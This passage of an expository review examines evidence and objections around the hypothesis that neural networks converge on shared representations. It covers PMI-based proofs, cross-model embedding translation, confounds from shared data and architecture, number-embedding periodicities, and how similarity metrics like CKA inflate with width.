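Huh and colleagues also describe an imaginary world in which they can prove convergence for one family of learners. They present the representation these learners converge on as one candidate for the shared representation. The world is a sequence of separate events, each of which produces an observation, such as a picture or a word. The mapping from events to observations is one-to-one, so an event always produces the same picture and no two events share a picture.

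Suppose there are four events, each making up a quarter of the sequence: seeing a crane (the bird), a heron, a crane (the machine) or a bulldozer. Now pick two observations made close together in time. The probability of getting a particular ordered pair depends on how the two events are related:

| Pair | Probability | Probability by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same event twice | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2 | 1 |
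| Two different birds, or two different machines | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 | 0 |
| A bird and a machine | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/2 | −1 |

The last column is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

P(a, b) is the probability of the pair, and P(a) and P(b) are the overall probabilities of a and b. The table uses base-2 logarithms, but the choice of base affects only the scale. The score that Karkada and colleagues used for the months is close to PMI when pairs occur nearly as often as chance predicts.

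The proof then has four steps.

1. A contrastive learner sees pairs of pictures. Half come from moments close together, and half combine moments picked at random. It has to estimate the odds that a pair came from moments close together. For a crane and a heron, the correct odds are 1 to 1, because the pair is equally common in both halves. For a heron and a bulldozer they are 1 to 2. In general the correct odds are P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)), and their logarithm is the PMI. If the two kinds of pair aren't equally common, every log-odds value shifts by the same constant.
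2. The learner gives each picture a vector and uses the dot product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds. Training therefore pushes the dot products towards PMI plus a constant.
3. Suitable vectors have to exist. In this world they do if the constant is 1, which makes the required dot products 2, 1 and 0. The bird crane could be (1,1,0,0,0,0), the heron (1,0,1,0,0,0), the machine crane (0,0,0,1,1,0) and the bulldozer (0,0,0,1,0,1).
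4. Now replace each picture with its own distinct word. This only relabels the events, so the probabilities and the PMI stay the same, and a learner that sees only words is pushed towards the same dot products, up to a constant.

The constants don't affect distances, because the squared distance between two vectors is

PMI(a, a) + PMI(b, b) − 2 PMI(a, b),

where any constant cancels. In both models, the two birds are 1.41 apart and a bird is 2 away from a machine. The models have learned the same geometry, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, without ever seeing each other's data.

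Step 3 can fail because not every table of numbers can be written as dot products between vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that it works if every event recurs often enough near itself and all pairs of different events occur together at nearly the same rate. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the four-event world doesn't meet them and still has an exact solution.

The proof relies on the argument from data statistics and one additional premise, that pictures and words have the same co-occurrence statistics. This premise must hold in the imaginary world because observations there are one-to-one, but it may not hold for real pictures and words.

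### Where the proof breaks

English uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine. If the words in the example do the same, they are no longer one-to-one with the events. "Crane" now makes up half of all words. It pairs with "heron" with probability 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32, compared with 1/8 by chance, so the PMI is −0.42. Its PMI with itself is 0.32. Recalculating the distances gives:

| Pair | Distance between pictures | Distance between words |
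|---|---|---|
| Crane (bird) and heron | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Crane (machine) and heron | 2 | 1.47 |
| Crane (bird) and crane (machine) | 2 | 0 |
| Heron and bulldozer | 2 | 2 |

Both models have learned their data perfectly, yet they disagree. Larger networks and more training won't help, because the words don't contain the distinction. A longer description, such as "a crane wading through a marsh", would include it.

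Random variation is less of a problem than lost information. An event may have several possible photographs, with one chosen independently each time. If every photograph belongs to only one event, the probabilities of choosing particular photographs cancel in the PMI ratio, so the PMI between two photographs equals the PMI between their events.

Huh and colleagues discuss the limits of one-to-one observation. For example, no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the information two inputs share caps how closely their representations can agree. To test this, they had a language model shorten very detailed picture captions to various lengths. Longer captions produced higher agreement between language and vision models. Details missing from the captions therefore probably account for some of the gap below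 1 in the Wikipedia test, though the experiment can't determine how much.

The proof also covers only contrastive learners, while the language models in the Wikipedia test were trained to predict text. It also assumes that pictures and words record the same events in the same proportions. People photograph weddings more often than tax returns, but they may not write about the two in the same proportion.

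Huh and colleagues found one real case that looks roughly like the ideal. They calculated the PMI of colours that appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and used it to arrange the colours in three dimensions. The arrangement resembled both a standard map of how people perceive colour and the arrangement of 20 colour words in language models. But colour is an especially favourable case, because a few words cover most of it and people largely agree on how to use them.

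### Translating between text models without paired examples

The best later evidence for shared geometry comes from embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for uses such as search. Different models give the same text quite different vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's vectors into another's. They trained it on a million vectors from each model, computed from separate sets of Wikipedia-based text, so it had no examples of the same text embedded by both models.

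Vec2vec passes both sets of vectors through a common space. It is trained to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's real ones, to return a vector to its starting point after translating it there and back, and to preserve the dot products between vectors. To test a translated vector, Jha and colleagues checked whether the nearest of the target model's vectors belonged to the same text, out of 800 candidates for tweets and 8,192 in the other tests. The results below exclude pairs of text models built on the same underlying network.

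| Test | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|
| Between text models, on Wikipedia-based text | 82–100% |
| Between text models, on tweets | 53–100% |
| Between text models, on medical records | 1–60% |
| From a text model to CLIP | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to a text model | 0–72% |

The Wikipedia results are remarkable because vec2vec had to match the two clouds of vectors by their shapes. Similar distances aren't enough. In the world of cranes and bulldozers, swapping the birds and the machines leaves every distance unchanged, so the distances can't be used to determine which are which. Vec2vec can succeed only if the geometry of real text is shared and irregular enough to have one good match.

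Jha and colleagues call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is stronger because it says a system can learn the translation without paired examples, but it covers only models with the same objective and the same type of input. The CLIP results come closest to going beyond those limits, but every input was still text, and translation almost always failed with two of the five text models. The medical results suggest that a translation learned from general text doesn't always work on specialised material. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

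Schnaus and colleagues did match pictures with words in a smaller experiment, described in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026). Using only the geometry within each type of model, they labeled 51.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance. That is good evidence of shared structure, although there were only ten classes to match.

### Molecules and simulated environments

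Scientific models are a useful test because their inputs are less like everyday photographs and prose. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others received the coordinates of its atoms. On a standard collection of small molecules, some pairs of one string model and one coordinate model had more similar representations than any pair of vision and language models that Huh and colleagues had compared.

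The choice of molecules helps explain the high agreement. Most were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string already contained most of the information in the coordinates. The observations were therefore unusually close to one-to-one, and the proof predicts high agreement in that case.

Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately also had representations more similar to the best model's. When these models received molecules unlike anything in their training data, they agreed less about which molecules were close neighbours but more about the overall arrangement. Nearly all the models had collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information, so networks can evidently agree because they all miss the same information. In the model whose errors Edamadaka and colleagues plotted, energy predictions were also worse for these molecules.

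*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action, such as pushing an object or moving a rope. Each network combined a different frozen image model with a trainable predictor of the same architecture. The researchers chose the network that planned best overall as a reference and measured how similar the other predictors became to it during training.

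Predictors that used transformer image models mostly grew more similar to the reference. Their similarity usually fell at the start of training and then often recovered, so it wasn't simply inherited from the image models. A predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed different. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture. However, the ResNet version was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, and the hypothesis predicts that weak models will differ from strong ones, so the experiment can't show whether the difference came from architecture or weakness.

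### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, had already proposed a related idea in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). He suggested that most physical systems have a short summary that contains nearly everything about them that matters far away. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. He proposed that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind and machine would learn roughly the same ones.

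*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this claim. Suppose two people each watch a different thousand tosses of the same bent coin. The coin's bias accounts for everything the two runs have in common, and either run is enough to estimate it closely. The paper proves that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that agents with different models of the world can translate a concept. How many everyday concepts meet these conditions remains an empirical question.

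Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Two networks might both represent the coin's bias but arrange everything else differently, which would fit Wentworth's hypothesis and still give a low neighbour score. A score of 0.16 is therefore weaker evidence against his hypothesis than against the claim that whole representations are converging. Two networks could also have identical geometry without having any concept that people use. Wentworth wanted an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the natural abstractions in an environment, so that researchers could check whether networks and people had learned them.

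### Shared relations or access to reality?

*Reality and Practice* accepts the measurements and the mathematics but objects that neither requires an ideal reality behind the data, because both concern only relations. The measurements compare similarities between inputs, and the proof ends with a co-occurrence statistic. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper proposes that pictures and words match because people use them together in a shared physical world. If models are converging, then on this interpretation they are converging on a record of human practice, which changes over time.

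Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similar relations don't determine what a representation is about. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. We can't tell from correlation alone whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs and badly lit horses and is always right. A second network with the same state has the same ambiguity.

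They suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses the state for, and what counts as success or failure. If later layers use it to predict barking, for example, and the prediction fails for horses, we have some reason to call the horse an error. Researchers could investigate this by tracing and altering circuits, but no similarity score can answer the question.

Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

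1. Different models share some structure.
2. They share more of it over time.
3. The shared structure is accurate.
4. It is becoming more accurate.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Ramidi and Scharp defend the first and reject the fifth. In one of their examples, the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", and so do pictures of dragons. Dragons don't exist, so this shared structure can't come from them. Ramidi and Scharp think it comes from patterns in human experience, which people reproduce when they write, draw and take photographs.

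Huh and colleagues can partly answer the dragon objection. They allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. The word "dragon" and a picture of one could then be two observations of the same event, even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp therefore go too far in saying that the framework can't model this case. But the reply makes the hypothesis much less ambitious, because "reality" now includes whatever people write about and draw in similar ways.

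A bolder reply is that relations are all anyone learns about the world. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes this tradition as structural realism, which holds that science discovers structures that exist in nature. Its supporters point out that scientists often keep a theory's mathematical structure after abandoning the things it was supposed to describe. For instance, they kept Fresnel's equations for light after they stopped believing in the ether. If structural realism is right, a model that captured only relations would have captured what scientists learn about the world.

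This answers the complaint that relations aren't enough, but not the complaint about where those relations come from. Structural idealists hold that people impose structure on their experience to organise it and make predictions. Models trained on human text and photographs could also converge if the idealists were right, so their agreement doesn't show which of the two views is right.

The more modest claim that the models are accurate is easier to test, but agreement between them doesn't establish it, since two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree whatever the temperature is. The materials models give better evidence because researchers could compare their predictions with separately calculated energies, and the more accurate models did tend to agree more. But the same models also agreed closely overall on molecules that they represented badly. To find out whether models represent the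 world more accurately as they converge, researchers would need to check whether growing agreement still goes with correct predictions of new physical measurements, especially ones unlike the training data.

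## The objection that networks agree because they share data and design

Agreement between models is better evidence about the world if the models reached it independently. When twenty newspapers print the same agency report, their readers still have only one source. Sceptics of convergence think neural networks have a similar problem. Li, Vu and colleagues point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books.

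Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis largely accept this objection. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that nobody can make training data fully independent at the scale of current models. It calls models "independently trained" if they differ in architecture, objective, optimisation and data selection, even if some of their data came from the same sources.

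Two models can share examples, statistics or design, and it matters which of these makes them agree. They share examples if the same web page or photograph was in both training sets. They share statistics if their examples differ but contain the same regularities, as two families' holiday photographs might. They share design if they have the same kind of architecture, tokenizer, objective or optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of weight). Agreement that disappeared once two models had no examples in common would tell us little about the world. But Huh and colleagues' proof predicts agreement from shared statistics, so such agreement counts against their hypothesis only if the statistics come from human habits rather than from the world.

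### Varying the overlap directly

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much their training sets overlapped. In one experiment, they varied the share of pictures in each class that both networks saw, from none to all, for image classifiers and for a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures. For small language models, they varied the share of text blocks in the same way. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every case, both on new data similar to the training data and on unfamiliar data, such as photographs of house numbers for networks trained on animals and vehicles.

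Even when the two networks in a pair had no training pictures in common, they had the same architecture and objective, and their pictures came from the same collection. The experiment therefore measures how much shared examples add to whatever agreement shared data statistics and design already produce.

Another experiment kept the pictures identical and varied the labels. Each picture had one of eight shapes, ten digits and ten colours:

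| First network's labels | Second network's labels | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Two of the properties | A different two | 80 or 100 each |
| All three properties | All three properties | 800 each |

CKA rose as the networks' labels overlapped more, so shared examples can't be the whole explanation. However, the pairs with identical labels also had by far the most detailed labels. A network that must report shape, digit and colour needs to keep more information about each picture, which could make two networks more similar whether or not their tasks matched. Li and colleagues could have separated these effects by training a pair in which both networks reported only the shape.

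Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much we learn about one from knowing the other. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared labels and 0.747 when they increased both together. These figures are not a reliable ranking of causes, because the figure for labels comes from one architecture and one artificial collection, while the others are averages over several. Mutual information is also high for any reliable relationship, including a negative one. In the combined experiment, CKA fell as overlap rose for classifiers trained on two of the collections, when the test pictures were of the familiar kind.

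These results show that overlap in training data can cause similar representations, which earlier comparisons of finished models could not show. They don't show how much of the similarity between large language models comes from Common Crawl, because the networks were small and both networks in each pair had the same architecture.

### Objectives and architectures

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 existing vision models to test whether models that are similar on one collection of pictures are also similar on another. For each of 23 collections, they computed CKA for every pair of models, and they correlated these scores between collections. A high correlation means that if models A and B are more alike than A and C on photographs of flowers, the same usually holds on other pictures, such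 as medical scans. The average correlation was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs mostly carried over from one collection to another.

The training objective affected the results more than architecture or size did. Models trained on pictures paired with text had the most similar representations. Self-supervised models were less similar to each other, but their similarities varied the least from one collection to the next, while those of ordinary classifiers varied the most.

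This makes shared objectives a plausible cause of agreement. However, the correlation measures how stable the similarities are, not how large they are, and two models can be consistently different. The effects of objective and training data were also hard to separate. For example, only models trained on pictures with text had used the very largest training sets, and none of those models had trained on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues also left out models trained on specialised or artificial images, which may make training data look less important than it is. When they tested models trained on less varied data, training data did affect consistency.

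Ciernik and colleagues also found that the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their representations depends on the test images. Many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations on ImageNet, but accurate models were nearly always similar on datasets limited to one domain. They suggest that varied photographs contain more contextual clues, so there are more ways to classify them correctly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that the models alone are unlikely to explain their similarity, since a representation depends on both the input and the network.

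The evidence on architecture in language models is thinner. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text from left to right with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. The three were more similar to each other than to FLAN-T5 by CKA, and architecture predicted similarity better than the training organisation or the source of the data. But the mutual nearest-neighbour score didn't separate FLAN-T5 from the other three, and one bidirectional model isn't enough to distinguish the effect of architecture from the effects of FLAN-T5's other differences.

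### Untrained networks that agree

If design is enough to produce agreement, networks should agree before they have learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models from eight families. They used 800 questions, 200 from each of four benchmarks, and recorded each model's representation at the last token of the question. They then did the same with untrained versions of the models, whose weights were random:

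| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more similar to each other than the trained models were, by both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement comes from architecture, and that training makes models diverge from a common starting point.

Architecture is at best a partial explanation for why untrained networks agree. Random weights contain no information about which questions are alike, so that information has to come from the questions. In an untrained transformer, each token has a random vector, and attention averages the vectors of the preceding tokens fairly evenly. Two questions that share many words will therefore get similar representations in almost any such network. The four benchmarks also differ in format and length, so untrained models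 could easily agree about which questions came from the same benchmark.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already described this problem in image networks and proposed a correction. Let K be one of the two similarity tables that CKA compares, and let K₀ be the same kind of table computed from the raw pixels. The correction finds the number a that makes K − aK₀ as small as possible, does the same for the other network, and compares the two resulting tables.

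Suppose that each network's table is K₀ plus a part one third as large, and that these two parts are unrelated to K₀ and to each other. The uncorrected score is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, which looks like close agreement. The corrected score is 0, because the networks have nothing in common except their inputs.

Cui and colleagues tested this correction on the first layer of some image classifiers. Before it was applied, two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and a copy of it trained further on other images. The correction reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The trained pair wasn't independent, since one network started as a copy of the other.

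In a second, fairer test, they compared one network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, to see whether these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. In each of the first four blocks of layers, the corrected score identified every trained pair as more similar. Without the correction, CKA identified at most 28% in the fourth block. In the last four blocks, even the corrected score identified almost none. The correction therefore revealed learned similarity in the early layers, but the later layers of these networks, which had trained on different tasks, still looked no more alike than those of random networks.

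Usama and Chang cite the warning from Cui and colleagues but report no corrected scores. Their untrained models probably agreed in large part because of input geometry, and applying the correction to the same 800 questions would be a fairly easy way to test this.

The baseline also doesn't show that trained models agree because of their architecture. Training could replace the initial similarity with a different one, and the comparison of 162 vision models suggests that this can happen. The first layer may be an exception, since *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) reports that the CKA between its representations before and after training can be close to 1. In the language models, the gap may also depend heavily on depth. Trained models had a CKA of 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in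 the layers after. The average of 0.612 may therefore be low mainly because models differ in their last layers.

### The same spikes in every model

The explanations are easier to tell apart with numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the vectors that language models assign to the tokens for 0 to 999, varying the training text, architecture, optimiser and tokenizer.

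Earlier work had found that these vectors contain repeating patterns. If e(n) is the vector for the number n, the strength of a pattern with frequency ν is the squared length of

F(ν) = (1/√1000) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn),

where the sum runs over all the numbers. A spike at ν = 1/10 means that part of the vector tends to repeat every ten numbers, so that numbers with the same last digit have something in common on average.

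Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system trained on ordinary language, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern without a model when they replaced each number's vector with the number's frequency in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than the numbers next to them.

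A researcher who saw only the spikes might conclude that all these systems had learned about last digits. To check, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the remainder when n is divided by T. They reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A probe for last digits that is right 55% of the time has a κ of 50. They trained three networks on the same text, about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, and compared them with the raw frequencies:

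| System | κ for odd or even | κ for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | About 0 | About 0 |
| Raw token frequencies | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from it.

For example, suppose that each number's "vector" is a single value, which averages 0.1 for even numbers and −0.1 for odd ones, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The Fourier calculation combines all thousand numbers, so the small difference adds up, and the spike at period 2 is about eleven times the average background. But a probe has to classify one number at a time. Its best rule is to guess "even" whenever the value is positive, which is right only 54% of the time.

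Fu and colleagues prove a general version of this. The kind of probe they used can't do better than guessing unless there is a pattern at period T or one of its harmonics. However strong that pattern is, a linear probe may still do hardly better than guessing, because its accuracy also depends on how much the representations of numbers with the same remainder vary, and in which directions. In the LSTM, this variation was very uneven and hid the periodic signal.

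### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues then altered the training text, or how much of it the transformer could use at once, and retrained the network each time. The spikes survived every change, but the probe scores did not:

| Change | κ for last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
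| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

In the last row, the only remaining information about a number is how often it appears. That was enough to produce the spikes, so they can't be evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic or the things people count. All networks trained on human text receive roughly the same number frequencies, even if they were trained on different documents.

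Remainders need more information from the text to become readable. κ was 45.0 when the transformer could see only one number at a time but could still learn from the surrounding words, and 28.8 when numbers kept realistic neighbours but lost their connection with the words. Both sources of information evidently help, and longer contexts help further. The network with readable remainders also learned to add 6-digit and 9-digit numbers faster than the one trained on randomised numbers, although the randomised text had lost other information about numbers too.

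### What the design contributes

Next, Fu and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the network or the optimiser. AdamW is a standard optimiser, and Muon is a newer one:

| Network | κ for last digit with Muon | κ for last digit with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2, another recurrent network | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not tested | About 0 |

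Neither optimiser was better for every architecture. Two kinds of classical word embedding trained on the same text scored 27.1 and 29.3.

Older recurrent networks seem able to learn this structure, despite the LSTM's failure. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, κ rose to 85 for odd or even and 39 for last digits. This single design choice strongly affected whether the structure in the text became readable in the vectors.

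As with the ResNet planner, the LSTM may simply have been a weaker model. Excluding embeddings, it had about half as many weights as the transformer, and its vectors seemed to contain little beyond the frequencies of numbers. To separate the effect of architecture from that of a weaker model, researchers would have to compare an LSTM and a transformer that predict text equally well.

### Tokenizers and number bases

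Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. The numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split each one into groups of three digits. To add 476,815 and 291,640, the network adds 815 and 640, writes 455 and carries 1, then adds 476, 291 and 1 to get 768. Each group of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. With both optimisers, the networks learned the familiar periods of 2, 5 and 10, and probes could read the remainders almost perfectly.

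When every number and sum was below 1,000, each fitted into one token and nothing wrapped around. The sum 300 + 200 = 500 is true whether numbers wrap at 1,000 or at 1,111, so the task did not favour periods that divide 1,000. The patterns then depended on the optimiser and the random start, and the probes did no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues found a similar difference with 6-digit addition, where remainders were readable when the tokenizer split the numbers but not when it kept most of them whole.

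The periods also depended on the base in which the numbers were written. In base 10 the networks learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they learned no remainders that a probe could read. Fu and colleagues think this is because 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of different primes, which lets a network split the problem into smaller ones.

The network didn't learn a readable feature for evenness, even though an even number is even in any notation and its last digit in base 16 still shows this. This is some evidence against the view that networks discover facts about numbers themselves.

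Larger models trained on ordinary text give the other side a better argument. Fu and colleagues ran their probes on eight existing models, including these:

| Model | Weights | κ for 2 | κ for 10 | κ for 3 | κ for 7 | κ for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

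Decimal notation makes remainders for 2, 5 and 10 easy to find, because they depend only on the last digit, but there is no such shortcut for 7. If larger models keep acquiring remainders that the notation doesn't make easy, they may be converging on something closer to the numbers themselves. But DeepSeek-V3 is also much newer than GPT-2 and was trained on different text, which could have included far more mathematics. Comparing models that differ only in size would be a better test.

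### Different texts about the same world

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis have a good reply to the complaint about shared statistics, which is that the world itself can produce them. Two people who have never met may both write in their diaries that snow fell in January, because it snowed in both their towns. If models trained on those diaries agree about January, they do so because of shared statistics that come from the weather. Removing everything that two datasets have in common would also remove the world's influence on them. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* makes a similar point and acknowledges that separating shared data from shared world structure remains an open question at scale.

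The reply doesn't cover every statistic, though. People prefer round numbers because they count in tens, which is a convention. Even the circle of months, which follows from a symmetry in how often words appear together, reflects both nature and convention. The seasons come from the Earth's orbit, but people chose to divide the year into twelve parts. A model could learn the same circle from either the weather or the calendar, so we can't tell from its shape alone which one mattered.

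### Models of different languages

Comparing models trained on different languages removes most of the shared examples and much of the shared vocabulary. Many studies use multilingual models, which *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes in its review as single networks trained on several languages together. The languages then share weights, which could easily lead to shared representations, so training a separate model for each language is a stronger test.

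*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared how three separate BERT models represented the same story in English, Chinese and French. Each model had learned only to predict words in its own language, but the paper found that their embedding spaces had a common internal structure. It also used the embeddings to predict the brain activity of people listening to the story, and concluded that speakers of different languages share some of this conceptual structure.

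This is good evidence against the idea that models agree only because they were trained on the same text. It is weaker evidence against shared design, because the three models had the same architecture and a similar number of weights. It also can't rule out that the agreement comes from shared human conventions, since English, Chinese and French speakers read translations of many of the same books, follow some of the same news and use the same decimal numbers.

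The languages in the training data also affect the details of a model's representations. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. It then aligned the models' English token embeddings and located English concepts along scales of meaning, such as one from red to white. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the English concepts more than changing the random seed did, and different languages could move the same concept towards opposite ends of a scale. The models may still agree on the broad arrangement of concepts.

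To measure how much translated text contributes, researchers need to control how much of it is in the training data. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) does this with models that each learn two languages. Its training sets contained the same facts, languages and number of examples, and differed only in how many events appeared in both languages. In one model, trained with 16% of events in both languages, the representations of examples involving Madrid were more similar to each other than to those of examples involving Bern, whatever the language. Among the Madrid examples, those in the same language had the most similar representations. The same method would work with a separate model for each language. If the two models represented Madrid similarly even when no event appeared in both training sets, translation could not be the reason.

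### Separating the world from human text

One useful experiment would be to train a model on instrument readings, such as unrounded temperatures, instead of written numbers, and give each value its own token. Temperatures usually change gradually, so nearby values would still tend to occur together, and the model should learn their order. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 should disappear if they come from human habits.

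Months provide another test because English speakers in Britain and Australia use the same calendar but have opposite seasons. Researchers could train one model on local writing from Britain and another on local writing from Australia, line up their representations of the months, and see where words such as "snow" and "beach" fall on the circle. If the representations depend on the writers' surroundings, each word's position should differ by about half a year between the two models. The Islamic calendar allows the reverse comparison, because its months follow a fixed order but drift through the seasons over about 33 years. Text covering several decades would therefore keep the order of the months but mostly remove their link to the weather. If a model trained on that text still represented the months as a clear circle, seasonal weather would not be necessary to produce the circle.

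A simulation could control both the world and the way it is recorded. Suppose magnets attract each other in world A and repel each other in world B, and everything else is the same. One network learns to predict what happens next in world A from camera images, and a second does so from a list of distances measured by a sensor. A third learns to predict world B from camera images. Researchers then show all three networks the same arrangements of objects, each in the format that network was trained on. If the networks mainly represent the world, the two trained on world A should have the most similar representations. If they mainly represent the format of their data, the two trained on camera images should have the most similar representations.

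The comparison would need Cui and colleagues' correction, since the two camera networks would receive identical pictures and could agree for that reason alone. It would also need untrained networks as a baseline and several architectures for each condition. The researchers would have to check that the networks predict about equally well, because otherwise a badly trained network's results could be mistaken for evidence that the world doesn't matter.

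## The objection that the agreement comes from how it is measured

Even in a well-designed comparison, most similarity scores come out above zero for unrelated representations. Gröger and colleagues found that this excess tends to grow with model size, so larger models can look more alike even when they aren't. The excess would do little harm if it were the same for every pair of models. Its growth with size is a serious problem for the Platonic hypothesis, because the main evidence for that hypothesis is that larger and more capable models agree more.

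### Why wide representations look alike

Suppose that we fill two tables with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Both have n rows, one per input, and they have d_x and d_y columns. CKA depends on how strongly the columns of one table vary together with the columns of the other. The true covariance of any two columns is zero, but in a sample of n rows it is almost never exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y pairs of columns, so the squared covariances add up, on average, to

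d_x d_y / (n − 1).

Apart from a constant that cancels, this is the numerator of CKA, and it grows faster with width than the denominator does. If both tables have n rows and d columns of pure, normally distributed noise, CKA is roughly d/(n + d).

The neighbour score behaves differently. Each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one table has a k in n − 1 chance of also being among its k nearest in the other, however wide the tables are. With 1,024 inputs and k set to 10, the chance level is 10/1023:

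| Width of both tables | Expected CKA | Expected neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

These widths are realistic. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions, the widths of the representations ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like narrower random tables, and the inflation is usually smaller than these figures suggest.

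### The best of many layers

Huh and colleagues kept only the best score from all pairs of layers, which is a second way that measurement raises the scores of deeper models. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, while two with 32 and 40 layers have 1,280, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

In one simulation, Gröger and colleagues compared layers of random numbers in models with 2 to 128 layers each, giving 4 to 16,384 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 4 would lie about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller. The gain also grows slowly, at most in proportion to √(log M) for M pairs. But deeper models also tend to be wider, so depth and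 width often both inflate their scores.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues' solution is to measure the chance level separately for each pair of models. To compare a vision model with a language model on 1,024 captioned pictures, one would do the following:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
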